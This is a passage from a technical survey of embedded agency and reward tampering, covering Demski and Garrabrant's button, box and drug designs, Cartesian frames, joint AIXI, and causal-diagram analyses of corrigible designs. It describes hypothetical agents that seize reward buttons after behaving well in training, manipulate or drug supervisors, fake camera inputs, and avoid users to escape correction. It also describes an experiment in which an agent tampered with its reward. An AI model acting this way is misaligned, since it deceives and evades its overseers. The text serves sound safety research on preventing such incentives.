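The hard problem arises when the designers can't write that function down, so the agent has to refer to values held by somebody else. In programming, a pointer is the address of some data. A program whose task is to make the number at an address as large as possible can write a larger number there. An agent whose task is to satisfy its supervisor's wishes could similarly change those wishes, because they are stored in her brain, which is part of the agent's world. A stable pointer would refer to her values without giving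 the agent a motive to alter them.

### Delegating to something more capable

*Embedded Agency* places this problem under "robust delegation", in which an agent that is too limited to achieve its goals creates a more capable successor to help. The original agent decides what the successor will be like, but the successor is far more intelligent, and the original may be unable to check or correct its work.

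The task is also hard for a successor that is trying to help. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to helping a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may be too irrational to have consistent goals, or may want something that makes no sense given how the world works. An adult could also make the toddler appear to want almost anything by asking questions in the right way. The warehouse robot exploited the same weakness when it asked its leading question.

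The original agent has to trust its successor without being able to predict everything the successor will do. People do this when they choose a route to an unfamiliar city and trust their future selves with the details of the drive. This trust is hard to justify formally. By Löb's theorem, an agent that trusts its future self because it trusts the conclusions of its own reasoning becomes inconsistent. If it instead trusts its future self for no reason, it may put off a task forever, always expecting to do it later. The positive results that Demski and Garrabrant report cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one.

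An agent inside its world faces this problem even if it never builds another agent, because its future self is also part of the environment. Keeping its own goals over time is therefore much the same task as passing them on to a successor.

### The button, the box and the drug

Demski and Garrabrant develop the problem of pointing at values through a series of designs, each meant to repair the one before.

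Suppose AIXI's programmers reward it by pressing a button whenever it does something they like. AIXI could earn reward by working out what they want, but it would earn more by taking control of the button. It may behave well during training and wait until after deployment to take control.

The programmers move the button inside the agent, as a sealed box that issues rewards based on what is happening in the world. The box could be an intelligent program that works out what people would want to reward, and it could punish any attempt to modify it.

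Suppose honest work earns 0.7 per step, 100 steps remain, and the box imposes a penalty of 20 for breaking it open. If breaking in takes one step and yields a reward of 1 at every later step, the agent earns $99-20=79$ by breaking in and 70 by working. A penalty of 30 would reduce the return from breaking in to 69, so the agent would keep working. But it would still gain from opening the box in any way that escaped detection. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent that understands its situation will be motivated to take control anyway. Their conclusion is too strong if the box detects every attempt and punishes it heavily enough. But they want a design that keeps working as the agent becomes more capable, and a more capable agent is more likely to find a way round the box.

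The next design keeps the same box, but the agent now uses it to evaluate plans, as Dewey's observation-utility agents use their utility function. A plan to break into the box therefore scores badly. Demski and Garrabrant are struck that "the problem vanishes" with this change, after the agent has worked against one safeguard after another.

**Learning what people want.** The designers still have to put the right goal in the box. If they can't write the goal down, the agent can learn it from people, as Dewey's value learner does, but then the agent has to identify people. Ordinary image recognition, which is only right most of the time, could bring the original problem back. For example, an agent that mistook mannequins for people might find the mannequins easier to satisfy.

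Even an agent that identifies people correctly might find it easier to change their values than to satisfy them. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about using the drug. An agent that wanted people to get what they value could be motivated to give them the drug. The agent's utility function would stay as the designers wrote it, and the agent would be right about what people wanted once they had taken the drug.

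### Does every store of value get hacked?

Demski and Garrabrant generalise from these cases: "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." Taken literally, this is too broad. For the agent that consults the box, the box is the repository of value, but the agent has no motive to hack it. The claim fits better when the agent's goal refers to something it can change, such as the state of a button or a person's wishes.

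They make a similar point in a footnote, suggesting that the fault resembles confusing the use of a word with its mention. "Paris is beautiful" uses the name to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the name itself. An agent uses its utility function when it scores outcomes with it. If the agent is instead told to maximise "whatever this function returns", its goal mentions the function, so it can succeed by changing the function. They add that this diagnosis doesn't obviously lead to a remedy.

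The timing of a person's wishes matters a great deal. Suppose the robot's supervisor wants ten things, none of them the drug, and the robot can do six of them. If she took the drug, the robot would do nothing but supply her with more of it.

| What the robot maximises | Score without the drug | Score with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| The share of her wishes fulfilled, going by what she wants at the time | 0.6 | 1 |
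| The share of her wishes fulfilled, going by what she wants now | 0.6 | 0 |

A robot that acts on her present wishes won't give her the drug. But it will also keep serving those wishes after she learns something new and changes her mind for good reasons. To allow for such changes, the designers would have to specify which influences on her values are legitimate. The robot also has to infer what she wants now from what she says and does, which it may be able to influence.

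Some earlier results suggest that manipulation isn't inevitable. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent's existing values affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the process. He reports that the problem "can be fully solved" for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, though he allows that this class may be too narrow. Everitt and Hutter's restricted agent likewise gains nothing by changing its reward. These results count against the word "anything" in Demski and Garrabrant's claim. But these designs protect only the learning process. An agent whose goal is to satisfy a person can learn her present values correctly and still want to change her future ones.

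### Which variety of Goodhart's law is it?

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people rely on them for control. *Embedded Agency* uses David Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 classification of four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for. In the table, the basketball and umbrella examples come from Demski and Garrabrant, and the other two apply the categories to the warehouse.

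| Variety | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure follows the goal imperfectly, so high scores are partly luck | A coach picks basketball players by height alone, and they turn out less good than their height suggested |
| Extremal | The highest scores come from unusual cases, where the measure no longer follows the goal | A camera counts diamonds correctly on an ordinary floor, but a poster of diamonds gets the highest count |
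| Causal | The measure and the goal occur together, but raising the measure doesn't advance the goal | Someone carries an umbrella to make it rain |
| Adversarial | Another agent manipulates the measure | A supplier learns that the camera counts glass as diamonds and delivers glass |

Demski and Garrabrant think these tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimisation gets stronger. Someone who has dealt with the mild cases may therefore still be unprepared for the severe ones.

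Demski and Garrabrant don't settle which variety explains the button and the drug. These may be extremal cases, because typical actions involve no tampering or manipulation, while the highest-scoring actions do. They may also be causal, because a press of the button normally goes with good behaviour and that connection breaks when the agent interferes. Demski and Garrabrant also allow that tampering may be a fifth variety, or "something all its own".

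The causal reading fits tampering imperfectly, because the person with the umbrella is mistaken about what causes rain, but an agent that seizes its reward button may know exactly what the button does. Only the designers have made a causal mistake, by relying on the button as a sign of good behaviour. Teaching the agent more about cause and effect would therefore make it better at tampering unless its goal also changed.

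If tampering is extremal, quantilisation should help. In the version Demski and Garrabrant describe, designers start with a set of options they trust on average, and the agent picks at random from the top-scoring fraction $f$. If the average error across the set is at most $c$, the agent overestimates its chosen option by at most $c/f$ on average. With $c=0.01$ and $f=0.1$, the bound is 0.1. But quantilisation doesn't solve the problem of delegation, because a quantilising agent has no special reason to build successors that also quantilise.

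They also see promise in changing where the feedback comes from, as in Everitt and colleagues' decoupled feedback. Ideally, the original agent would supply the feedback, but it doesn't know enough to judge a more capable successor. Paul Christiano proposed running many copies of the original agent, which would split hard questions into easier ones. The original agent would have to know how to split up a problem without creating parts that pursue harmful goals of their own.

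### Where the agent ends

Researchers disagree about the boundary between an agent and its world. Some treat it as a convenient fiction, since a robot and its warehouse are made of the same atoms. Others reply that boundaries are real and that a theory can define them.

Andrew Critch defines a living system as a part of the world with an inside, which he calls the viscera, and a boundary that approximately separates the inside from everything else. His examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, the fence around a yard and a national border. Some features of the boundary carry influence inwards and others carry it outwards. The inside and the boundary together make decisions that keep this arrangement going.

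On this definition, an agent's boundary can be real without being guaranteed, because the separation is only approximate and the system has to keep maintaining it. But a boundary around the agent doesn't protect a reward process outside it. The warehouse robot may have a sound casing and still receive its reward through a wire it can reach.

A boundary around the person might do more. Designers could try to forbid an agent from affecting her brain except through her senses, which would rule out the drug. The rule would still allow manipulation through ordinary speech, because a leading question and an honest one both reach her through her ears.

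Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames, introduced in 2020, doesn't require a single correct boundary. It starts with a set $W$ of possible worlds. A frame consists of a set $A$ of ways the agent could be, a set $E$ of ways everything else could be, and a rule that combines them into a world:

$$A \times E \to W.$$

The same worlds can have many frames. The agent might be the robot in one frame, the robot and its camera in another, and the robot and its supervisor working as a team in a third. Editing the reward program may then count as self-modification in one frame and as an action on the environment in another.

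Here is a frame for the robot alone, in which the environment varies only in whether the warehouse has a diamond in stock:

| The robot's option | Diamond in stock | No diamond in stock |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a diamond | Diamond in the goal area; camera shows a diamond | Goal area empty; camera shows nothing |
| Hold a photograph in front of the camera | Goal area empty; camera shows a diamond | Goal area empty; camera shows a diamond |
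| Cover the lens | Goal area empty; camera shows nothing | Goal area empty; camera shows nothing |

In Garrabrant's terms, an agent controls a fact if it has one option that guarantees the fact and another that rules it out. The robot controls whether the camera shows a diamond, because it can hold up the photograph or cover the lens. An agent observes a fact if it can make its choice depend on that fact in any way it likes.

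An agent can never both observe and control the same fact. If the robot could observe what the camera shows, one of its options would be to cover the lens if the camera shows a diamond and hold up the photograph if it doesn't. But a covered lens shows no diamond, and the photograph makes the camera show one, so this option contradicts itself in both cases. A reading that the agent fully controls is therefore not information for the agent, in this sense.

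However, a frame describes only what the agent can bring about. It doesn't mark any world as good or bad, so the designers still have to specify that the camera's reading matters only as a sign of real diamonds.

### A version of AIXI that predicts its own actions

In 2025, researchers working on AIXI tried to include the agent in its own model of the world. Wyeth and Hutter analysed the most direct approach, "joint AIXI". Standard AIXI's hypotheses predict its percepts (each an observation together with a reward) given its actions, but they don't explain the actions. In joint AIXI, each hypothesis predicts the whole alternating sequence of actions and percepts, so the rules that generate the percepts can also explain the agent's behaviour.

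Let $h$ be the history so far, $\nu_i$ a hypothesis and $w_i$ its initial weight. After choosing action $a_t$, joint AIXI predicts the next percept $e_t$ with

$$\xi(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\sum_i \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a_t)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(h\,a_t)}\;\nu_i(e_t\mid h\,a_t).$$

The fraction is the current weight of hypothesis $i$. It depends on how well that hypothesis predicted the agent's latest action, so the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the kind of world it is in. If two hypotheses start out equally likely and one gave the action a probability of 0.9 while the other gave it 0.1, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1.

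Wyeth and Hutter first prove that joint AIXI's predictor can fail in a trivial environment. At each step the agent chooses 0 or 1, and the environment returns the same number as the reward. For at least one sequence of actions, the total probability that the predictor gives to the correct rewards falls towards zero. With ordinary AIXI's predictor, this probability always stays above some fixed positive number.

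Their positive result uses a small correction, in which the agent rescales the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1. They can add up to less than 1 because some of the programs behind the hypotheses may stop producing output. With the correction, the agent learns any deterministic environment that its hypotheses cover, whatever actions it takes, in the sense that the probability it gives to the correct next percept approaches 1. Whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open question.

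The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. No computer program could generate the sequence of actions it relies on, and joint AIXI may never produce that sequence when choosing for itself. Wyeth and Hutter therefore don't know whether the agent would behave well in practice. Like the older model, joint AIXI also plans as though it will be free to choose the best available action at every later step, even if some of its hypotheses predict that something will overwrite its program.

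Joint AIXI still treats the reward as a trusted input. It receives the reward as part of the percept and picks the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. In the copying environment, the best policy is to choose 1 every time. Similarly, a warehouse robot that could write any number into its reward register would get the most reward by always writing the largest number the register can hold.

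Wyeth and Hutter also compare other ways of embedding AIXI. They doubt that Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded intelligence is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. They think more highly of "reflective AIXI", whose hypotheses can include agents like itself. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how it would treat repeated self-improvement.

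### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on reflective AIXI, mainly to explain how agents can learn while other agents are learning about them. Its agents hold beliefs about "universes". A universe $\lambda$ assigns a probability to every sequence of actions and percepts, so it describes the agent and its environment together.

A learner of this kind is guaranteed to converge on the truth if the true universe is among its hypotheses. This is hard to arrange, because the true universe contains the learner. Suppose two agents each have a list of strategies the other might follow. If the first agent's actual strategy is missing from the second agent's list, the designers can add it. But the second agent may then switch to a strategy that is missing from the first agent's list.

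The framework escapes this circle with a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs that can consult the same device. It avoids paradoxes by sometimes answering at random. The main results are as follows:

- The ideal embedded agent is itself a program that uses the oracle, so a universe containing several such agents is among the hypotheses that each of them considers.
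- After a finite time, with probability as close to 1 as one likes, the agents' predictions are nearly consistent and each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs.
- Agents that look only a fixed number of steps ahead may never reach the best response, even when the truth is among their hypotheses.
- With a prior that favours simple universes, an agent's beliefs about itself and its beliefs about its environment are always linked, because a universe takes less code to describe when its parts resemble each other.

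Under the last result, an agent can cooperate with a copy of itself. Suppose two copies each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner earns 0. If an agent assigns probability $q$ to its copy making the same choice, cooperating has an expected payoff of $3q$ and defecting has an expected payoff of $q+5(1-q)$, so cooperating is better when $q$ is above 5/7.

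None of this removes the motive to tamper. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the reward is still part of the percept, and the agent values a universe by

$$V_\lambda=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,r(e_k)\Big],$$

where $r(e_k)$ is the reward it receives at step $k$ and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. The agent has a better account of its place in the world than AIXI has, but like AIXI it would choose a delusion box once it believed that the box worked.

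An unusual set of prior beliefs could stop the agent from using the box. For any deterministic policy, the framework allows beliefs under which that policy is the agent's best response. An embedded agent might take any departure from its usual behaviour as strong evidence that it lives in a universe with little reward. If its usual behaviour were honest, it would never try the box. But another agent's beliefs could just as firmly make it keep using the box, and neither agent would gather the evidence needed to correct its beliefs.

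The framework doesn't cover cases in which the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy. Its listed open problems include how an embedded agent could change its goals while staying aligned with its previous ones.

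## Causal diagrams of when an agent gains by tampering, 2019 to 2021

By 2019, researchers had described agents that interfere with their reward signal, their utility function, their observations, the training of their reward function or their off switch. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) points out that this work often relied on philosophical arguments or on mathematical models designed for one kind of interference. This made it hard to see what the remedies had in common. In their paper on rocks and diamonds, released in 2019 and published in *Synthese* in 2021, Everitt and colleagues analysed the problems and remedies with one kind of diagram. Each way of tampering corresponds to a path through a diagram, and each remedy changes the agent to remove the harmful path.

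### How to read the diagrams

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. It has three kinds of node:

- A square is a decision, such as the robot's next action.
- A circle is a chance node, which stands for anything else that can vary, such as the positions of the diamonds.
- A diamond is a utility node, usually the reward for one step. The agent tries to maximise the sum of these.

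An arrow into a circle or diamond represents direct causal influence, and a probability distribution specifies the effect. An arrow into a square is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it makes the decision. The agent's policy can depend only on this information.

In the ordinary warehouse, the robot's first action $A_1$ affects the next state $S_2$, which determines the reward $R_2$ and also affects the state after it:

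$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2, \qquad A_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

Influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows) runs from a decision through that variable to a reward. The state $S_2$ lies on such a path, but the weather outside does not, because the robot can't change it.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains the idea with a hypothetical in which the agent's decision stays the same, but a variable $X$ takes the value it would have had under a different decision. If this changes the agent's utility, then to a first approximation the agent stands to gain from controlling $X$, or to lose if it no longer can.

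A causal diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can never prove that one exists, because the arrows don't show the size or direction of effects. No choice of probabilities makes $X$ worth influencing unless a path runs from the decision through $X$ to the reward. When there is such a path, *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves only that at least one choice of probabilities makes $X$ worth influencing. The proof constructs a case in which the decision is 0 or 1 and every variable on the path copies the one before it, so the reward equals the decision. The agent chooses 1 and gets a reward of 1, but it would get 0 if $X$ behaved as though the agent had chosen 0. The same diagram also fits a world in which the reward is always 1 and the agent gains nothing by influencing $X$. The theorem covers diagrams with a single decision, but Everitt and colleagues also apply the rule to diagrams with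 several.

A theorem showing that an agent will tamper must also assume something about the size of the rewards. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) assumes that an agent can rewire its reward to a fixed value higher than any genuine reward. An agent that acts optimally on its beliefs to maximise reward will then do so whenever it can.

### A grid with switchable rewards

To study reward-function tampering, Everitt and colleagues put the settings of the reward program on the grid itself. The grid holds one diamond, two rocks, a user and two special tiles. The observed reward is

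$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \cdot \#\text{diamonds in goal area} + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \cdot \#\text{rocks in goal area}.$$

Each setting $\Theta$ is either 1 or −1, and the agent flips a setting by stepping on its tile. The two settings start out reversed, but if the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects them to 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The designers don't want the agent to walk around the user or step on the tiles that hold the settings.

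The diagram for this grid contains a new path beside the ordinary one, where $\Theta_2$ stands for both settings at step 2:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2.$$

Everitt and colleagues therefore claim that a standard reward maximiser may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function, unless that function already gives the maximum reward in every state.

The table shows what an optimal agent of each design does on this grid, and its rewards per step once everything is in place.

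| Design | Behaviour | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward maximiser | Sets both settings to 1 and brings in the diamond and both rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Present-goal agent that plans for changes of goal | Avoids the user and both tiles, and brings in the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Present-goal agent that ignores changes of goal | Passes the user and brings in the diamond | 1 | 1 |
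| Direct learner | Asks the user about the goal and brings in the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual agent | Works out how the user would have set the rewards and brings in the diamond | 1 | 1 |

Measured by the intended reward, the worst agent is one that never touches the settings.

### Scoring plans with the present reward function

Both present-goal designs follow Schmidhuber's principle of judging future plans by the present goal, which Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimisation (RF stands for reward function). At step $k$, a standard agent maximises the expression on the left, while a current-RF agent maximises the one on the right:

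$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The only difference is the subscript on $\Theta$. The agent's action at step $k$ can affect the later settings $\Theta_t$, but $\Theta_k$ was in place before the agent acted. The agent therefore can't change $\Theta_k$, though it might prefer one that gives more reward.

To calculate the right-hand sum, the agent must be able to find out how the current function would score a state that hasn't occurred, which Everitt and colleagues call query access. This is easy if the function is a program on a nearby computer, but much harder if the score comes from a supervisor who gives it only after seeing the result.

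Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, describe an experiment with a similar grid, based on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which the player can change the rules by pushing words around. A standard learner quickly learned to push the reward word and then collect rocks, which were more plentiful than diamonds. The current-RF agent did not tamper, and it received less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds. It learned separate estimates of the future number of diamonds and of rocks in the goal area, and the current wording determined which estimate it maximised. The experimenters had therefore told it how to interpret the words, which is a large part of what query access requires.

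A current-RF agent can still undo its own work. It may push rocks into the goal area for several steps and then, after the user corrects the settings, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency. The two present-goal designs respond to it differently.

**An agent that plans for changes** is the realistic agent of 2016, which foresees how its later self will act. By the initial settings, a rock is worth 1 and a diamond −1. If the agent passes the user, its later self will bring in the diamond, for a score of −1 per step. If it walks around the user, it will bring in two rocks and score 2, so it walks around the user. The path responsible for this motive runs through the agent's own later action:

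$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

Everitt and colleagues claim that the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. This needs three assumptions:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it doesn't directly affect the rest of the world. If others can read it, the agent may change it to convince them that it is willing to cooperate.
- The reward function gives no information about how the world will change. If it does, the agent may alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.
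- The reward function scores only the state of the world, and not which reward function the agent has at the time. Omohundro's agent that valued having a zero function in its memory violates this assumption, and it had a reason to rewrite its goal.

**An agent that ignores changes**, like the ignorant agent of 2016, expects its present goal to govern all its later actions, so it sees no harm in passing the user. It sets off to collect rocks by the shortest route, which crosses the user's tile because a wall blocks the other direction. The user corrects the settings, and from then on the agent collects the diamond. Everitt and colleagues claim that this design has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function if the function is private and scores only the state. The function doesn't need to be private if the agent also plans as though its later selves won't see the later settings.

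The agent's good result on the grid depends partly on the layout. The agent has no motive to avoid the user or to look for them, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would go on collecting rocks. It also has no reason to avoid a settings tile that lies on its way.

The agent that plans for changes suits designers who worry more about accidental damage to the reward function than about mistakes they may need to repair. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, already plan for changes. Q-learning, which learns as if the agent will always take the best next action, may ignore them.

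Everitt and colleagues' 2019 version also distinguishes two degrees of corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction. A weakly corrigible agent has no incentive to stop the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent also has an incentive to keep the user able to update it, for instance by repairing a broken communication channel, and to avoid changes that are hard to reverse and that the user might later object to. Agents that ignore changes of goal are only weakly corrigible. For example, if the user is going to stop rewarding diamonds, such an agent will still start an unstoppable diamond-making process if it can, because its present reward function rewards diamonds.

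### A child who asks about a career

An agent would reconsider the diamond-making process if it expected its goal to change and treated the change as information about what the user had wanted all along. This approach works only if the agent cannot steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) states precisely what this requires.

In one example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Either parent gives a definite answer, which the child adopts as its goal. A successful banker gets a reward of 10 and a successful doctor gets 1, so the banker's goal is easier to satisfy. Whether the child can choose its own goal depends on what it believes about its parents.

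**If the parents agree**, but the child doesn't know what they think, then asking either of them reveals a fact that the child can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable. Let $\mu$ be a possible environment and $h$ the complete history of the agent's actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if the probability of each reward function $R$ has the form

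$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid \mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

The environment fixes the right reward function, through $P(R\mid\mu)$, and the history only gives evidence about the environment.

If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows this, the process is riggable. The child asks its mother and gets the easier goal. Suppose that asking her reduces the child's reward by 1 under either goal. The child still asks her, since $10-1=9$ is more than the 1 it would get by asking its father, even though it would have been better off not asking her, whichever career is right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process has a similar problem under some relabelling of its reward functions. The policy the agent ranks best is then certain to do worse than an alternative under every reward function it is learning about.

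If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask. The process is then unriggable, meaning the expected reward function is the same for every policy. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because the choice of parent still decides the outcome when the parents would disagree.

Being unriggable therefore protects less than it might seem to. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward function favours the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. Each function is still equally likely, so the agent hasn't rigged anything on average. But it is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

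Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that given a large enough set of possible environments, any unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable one. The equivalence can be artificial. In the coin-toss example, it holds only if the right goal when both parents say "banker" is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

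An agent can also score its actions by the goal it would have learned under some fixed policy. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent whose designers tell it to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write the reward itself. If the designers instead tell it to maximise the reward that somebody would have written if the agent had never been switched on, it can still write whatever it likes, but it learns nothing from this about what would otherwise have been in the envelope. This change makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

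They compared the two kinds of learner on a grid of twelve squares. From the starting point, the money was one step north, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that had asked neither parent gave each career a weight of one half. The counterfactual learner's goal was defined by a fixed policy of walking straight to the mother, so the right goal was whatever she would say. The table shows the value of the best policies, which they trained with Q-learning 1,000 times for each case.

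| What the parents will say | Ordinary learner, by its own reckoning | Ordinary learner, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either one equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the ordinary learner walks to its mother to hear an answer it already knows, because its goal changes only when it hears the answer. When both parents would say "doctor", it also knows this in advance and avoids asking. It takes the money while its goal is still undecided, which earns half of 10 by its own standard and nothing by the right one. When the parents' answers are independent, it asks its father because he is closer, and half the time his answer differs from the one its mother would give.

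The comparison assumes that the mother is right. The counterfactual learner does well by her standard because the experimenters chose a fixed policy of asking her. That choice depends on the designers' judgement, which nothing in the method checks.

### Learning the intended goal directly

Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams for two designs that learn without being able to steer. The direct learner tries to maximise the intended reward itself, and treats anything the user supplies as evidence about it. Its reward depends on the intended reward function $\Theta_*$, which was settled before the agent acted and which the agent never sees. The user's data $D_t$ can affect the reward only through what the agent then decides to do:

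$$A_1 \to D_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

When every path from a variable to the reward runs through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to get better information. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim that the only instrumental goal a direct learner may have for the user's data is to make it more informative about the intended reward. The claim rests on adapted versions of the three assumptions: the data does not directly affect the state of the world, the intended goal does not directly affect how the state changes, and the reward does not depend on the data.

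On the grid, the direct learner goes to the user as soon as possible, if it knows that the user's corrections are trustworthy. In the 2019 version, a fool always reports that rocks and diamonds are both worth 1. An agent that knows this learns nothing from asking the fool. Its expected belief after any plan is the same as its belief now:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\Theta_*\mid \text{future states and data})\,\big|\,\pi\big]=P(\Theta_*).$$

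The leading question in the warehouse fails for the same reason.

The design depends heavily on the likelihood, the agent's rule for how probable each piece of data is under each possible goal. Suppose the robot thinks its supervisor is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and it finds a forged note that reads "rocks". If its likelihood treats every note as hers, and her notes as right nine times out of ten, the robot becomes 90 per cent sure that she wants rocks. If its likelihood accounts for the fact that a forger would have written "rocks" whatever she wanted, the robot stays at 50 per cent.

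The robot can't learn the correct likelihood from experience, because it never observes the intended reward and has nothing to compare the notes with. The designers therefore have to specify the likelihood in advance. A proposal by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes that people pursue their goals roughly rationally, choosing better actions more often than worse ones. Everitt and colleagues object that corrupted data need not follow this pattern, since a forged note reflects the forger's aims.

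This agent is also easy to program wrongly. A programmer might have it make its best guess at the goal from the data so far and score every imagined future with that guess. The agent would then ignore changes of goal and have no reason to visit the user to learn more. A real direct learner has to work out, for each imagined future, what it would have learned about the goal by then.

### The reward function that would have been

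The counterfactual agent applies the envelope idea to the reward function. The designers choose a policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, that has as little influence as possible on what the user does. The agent predicts how the user would have set the reward function had it followed this policy, and scores its real actions accordingly:

$$\sum_{t} R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t).$$

The states $S_t$ result from the agent's real actions, and $\tilde\Theta_t$ is the reward function that the safe policy would have led to. On the grid, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user behaves can predict that the settings would then reward diamonds, so it collects the diamond, even if the real settings currently penalise diamonds.

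Everitt and colleagues claim that the counterfactual agent's only possible instrumental goal for the real reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. This claim rests on the same three assumptions as for the agent that plans for changes. The designers no longer have to specify how people's corrections depend on their wishes, because the agent can learn how its user responds, as long as the user would respond to the same causes in the same way under the safe policy.

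A drawback of this protection is that the agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy. Suppose the warehouse robot starts stacking rocks against the fire door, and the supervisor adds a penalty for this. The robot may ignore the penalty, because under the safe policy it would have stood next to her all day and she would never have thought of adding one.

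Both designs are hard to compute, and both can create harmful incentives to gather information. An agent that wants to know what its user prefers might interrogate her by force, even if it has no motive to bias her answers.

Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it is running, so the designers have to get it right beforehand. To keep repair possible, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent learn by an uninfluenceable process but ignore the effects of changes to that process. The agent then has no motive to stop the user from replacing the process if it goes wrong, for example with one that always returns the present reward function.

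### Fake diamonds on the camera

The designs so far protect the reward function, but an agent can leave the function alone and feed it false information. In Everitt and colleagues' grid for input tampering, the agent sees only four tiles, up and to its right. The reward function uses the same view and counts the diamonds in its latest observation of the goal area. Stepping on one of two special tiles adds a fake diamond to the view, and stepping on the other adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens, and adding a fifth clears them all.

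The grid has only one real diamond. An agent gets the most observed reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. In the diagram, $\Theta^O$ describes how the features that matter to the task produce the observation $O$, and the harmful path is

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2.$$

The claim is again that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper. Some changes in $\Theta^O$ are harmless, such as turning the camera, which also changes what the agent sees. The designers therefore have to specify an acceptable range of changes.

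An agent that shares a camera with its reward function blinds itself when it tampers with it, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent did. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that camera and still see, so a separate camera strengthens the motive to tamper.

The fix for the reward function doesn't carry over easily to the observation function. In principle, an agent could judge future states by its present observation function, just as a current-RF agent uses its present reward function. But designers wrote the reward function as a program, so they can give the agent a copy. They can't simply do this with the observation function, because how a warehouse appears in a camera image depends on light, lenses and everything in the room.

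### Rewards for histories and for beliefs

Rewarding the agent for its whole history of observations and actions, instead of for its latest observation, is one way to make the fake diamonds worthless. On this grid, the best honest plan is to step up, step right and stop. A reward function based on the full history can reward the agent only if it has done exactly this. In general, Everitt and colleagues claim that a history-based reward function that avoids input tampering exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably performs the task.

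The claim is true but of little practical use in this form. Designers who could write a reward function that rewards only one policy could program that policy directly. They need a function that gives high reward for success however the agent achieves it, and the claim doesn't show how to find one. A long memory also doesn't protect the function from replacement, because the old function no longer determines the agent's reward once a new one is in place. Designers therefore have to combine it with one of the earlier designs.

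Belief-based rewards develop Hibbard's proposal to compute utility from the agent's model of the world. The agent's predictive model summarises everything it has seen in a belief state, and the reward function scores that belief state. On the grid, the agent sees the real diamond before it adds any fakes, and it can always clear the lens by adding a fifth fake. Keeping track of the real diamond therefore helps its model predict what it will see once the lens is clear. A reward function that scores the believed position of that diamond would give no reward for the fakes.

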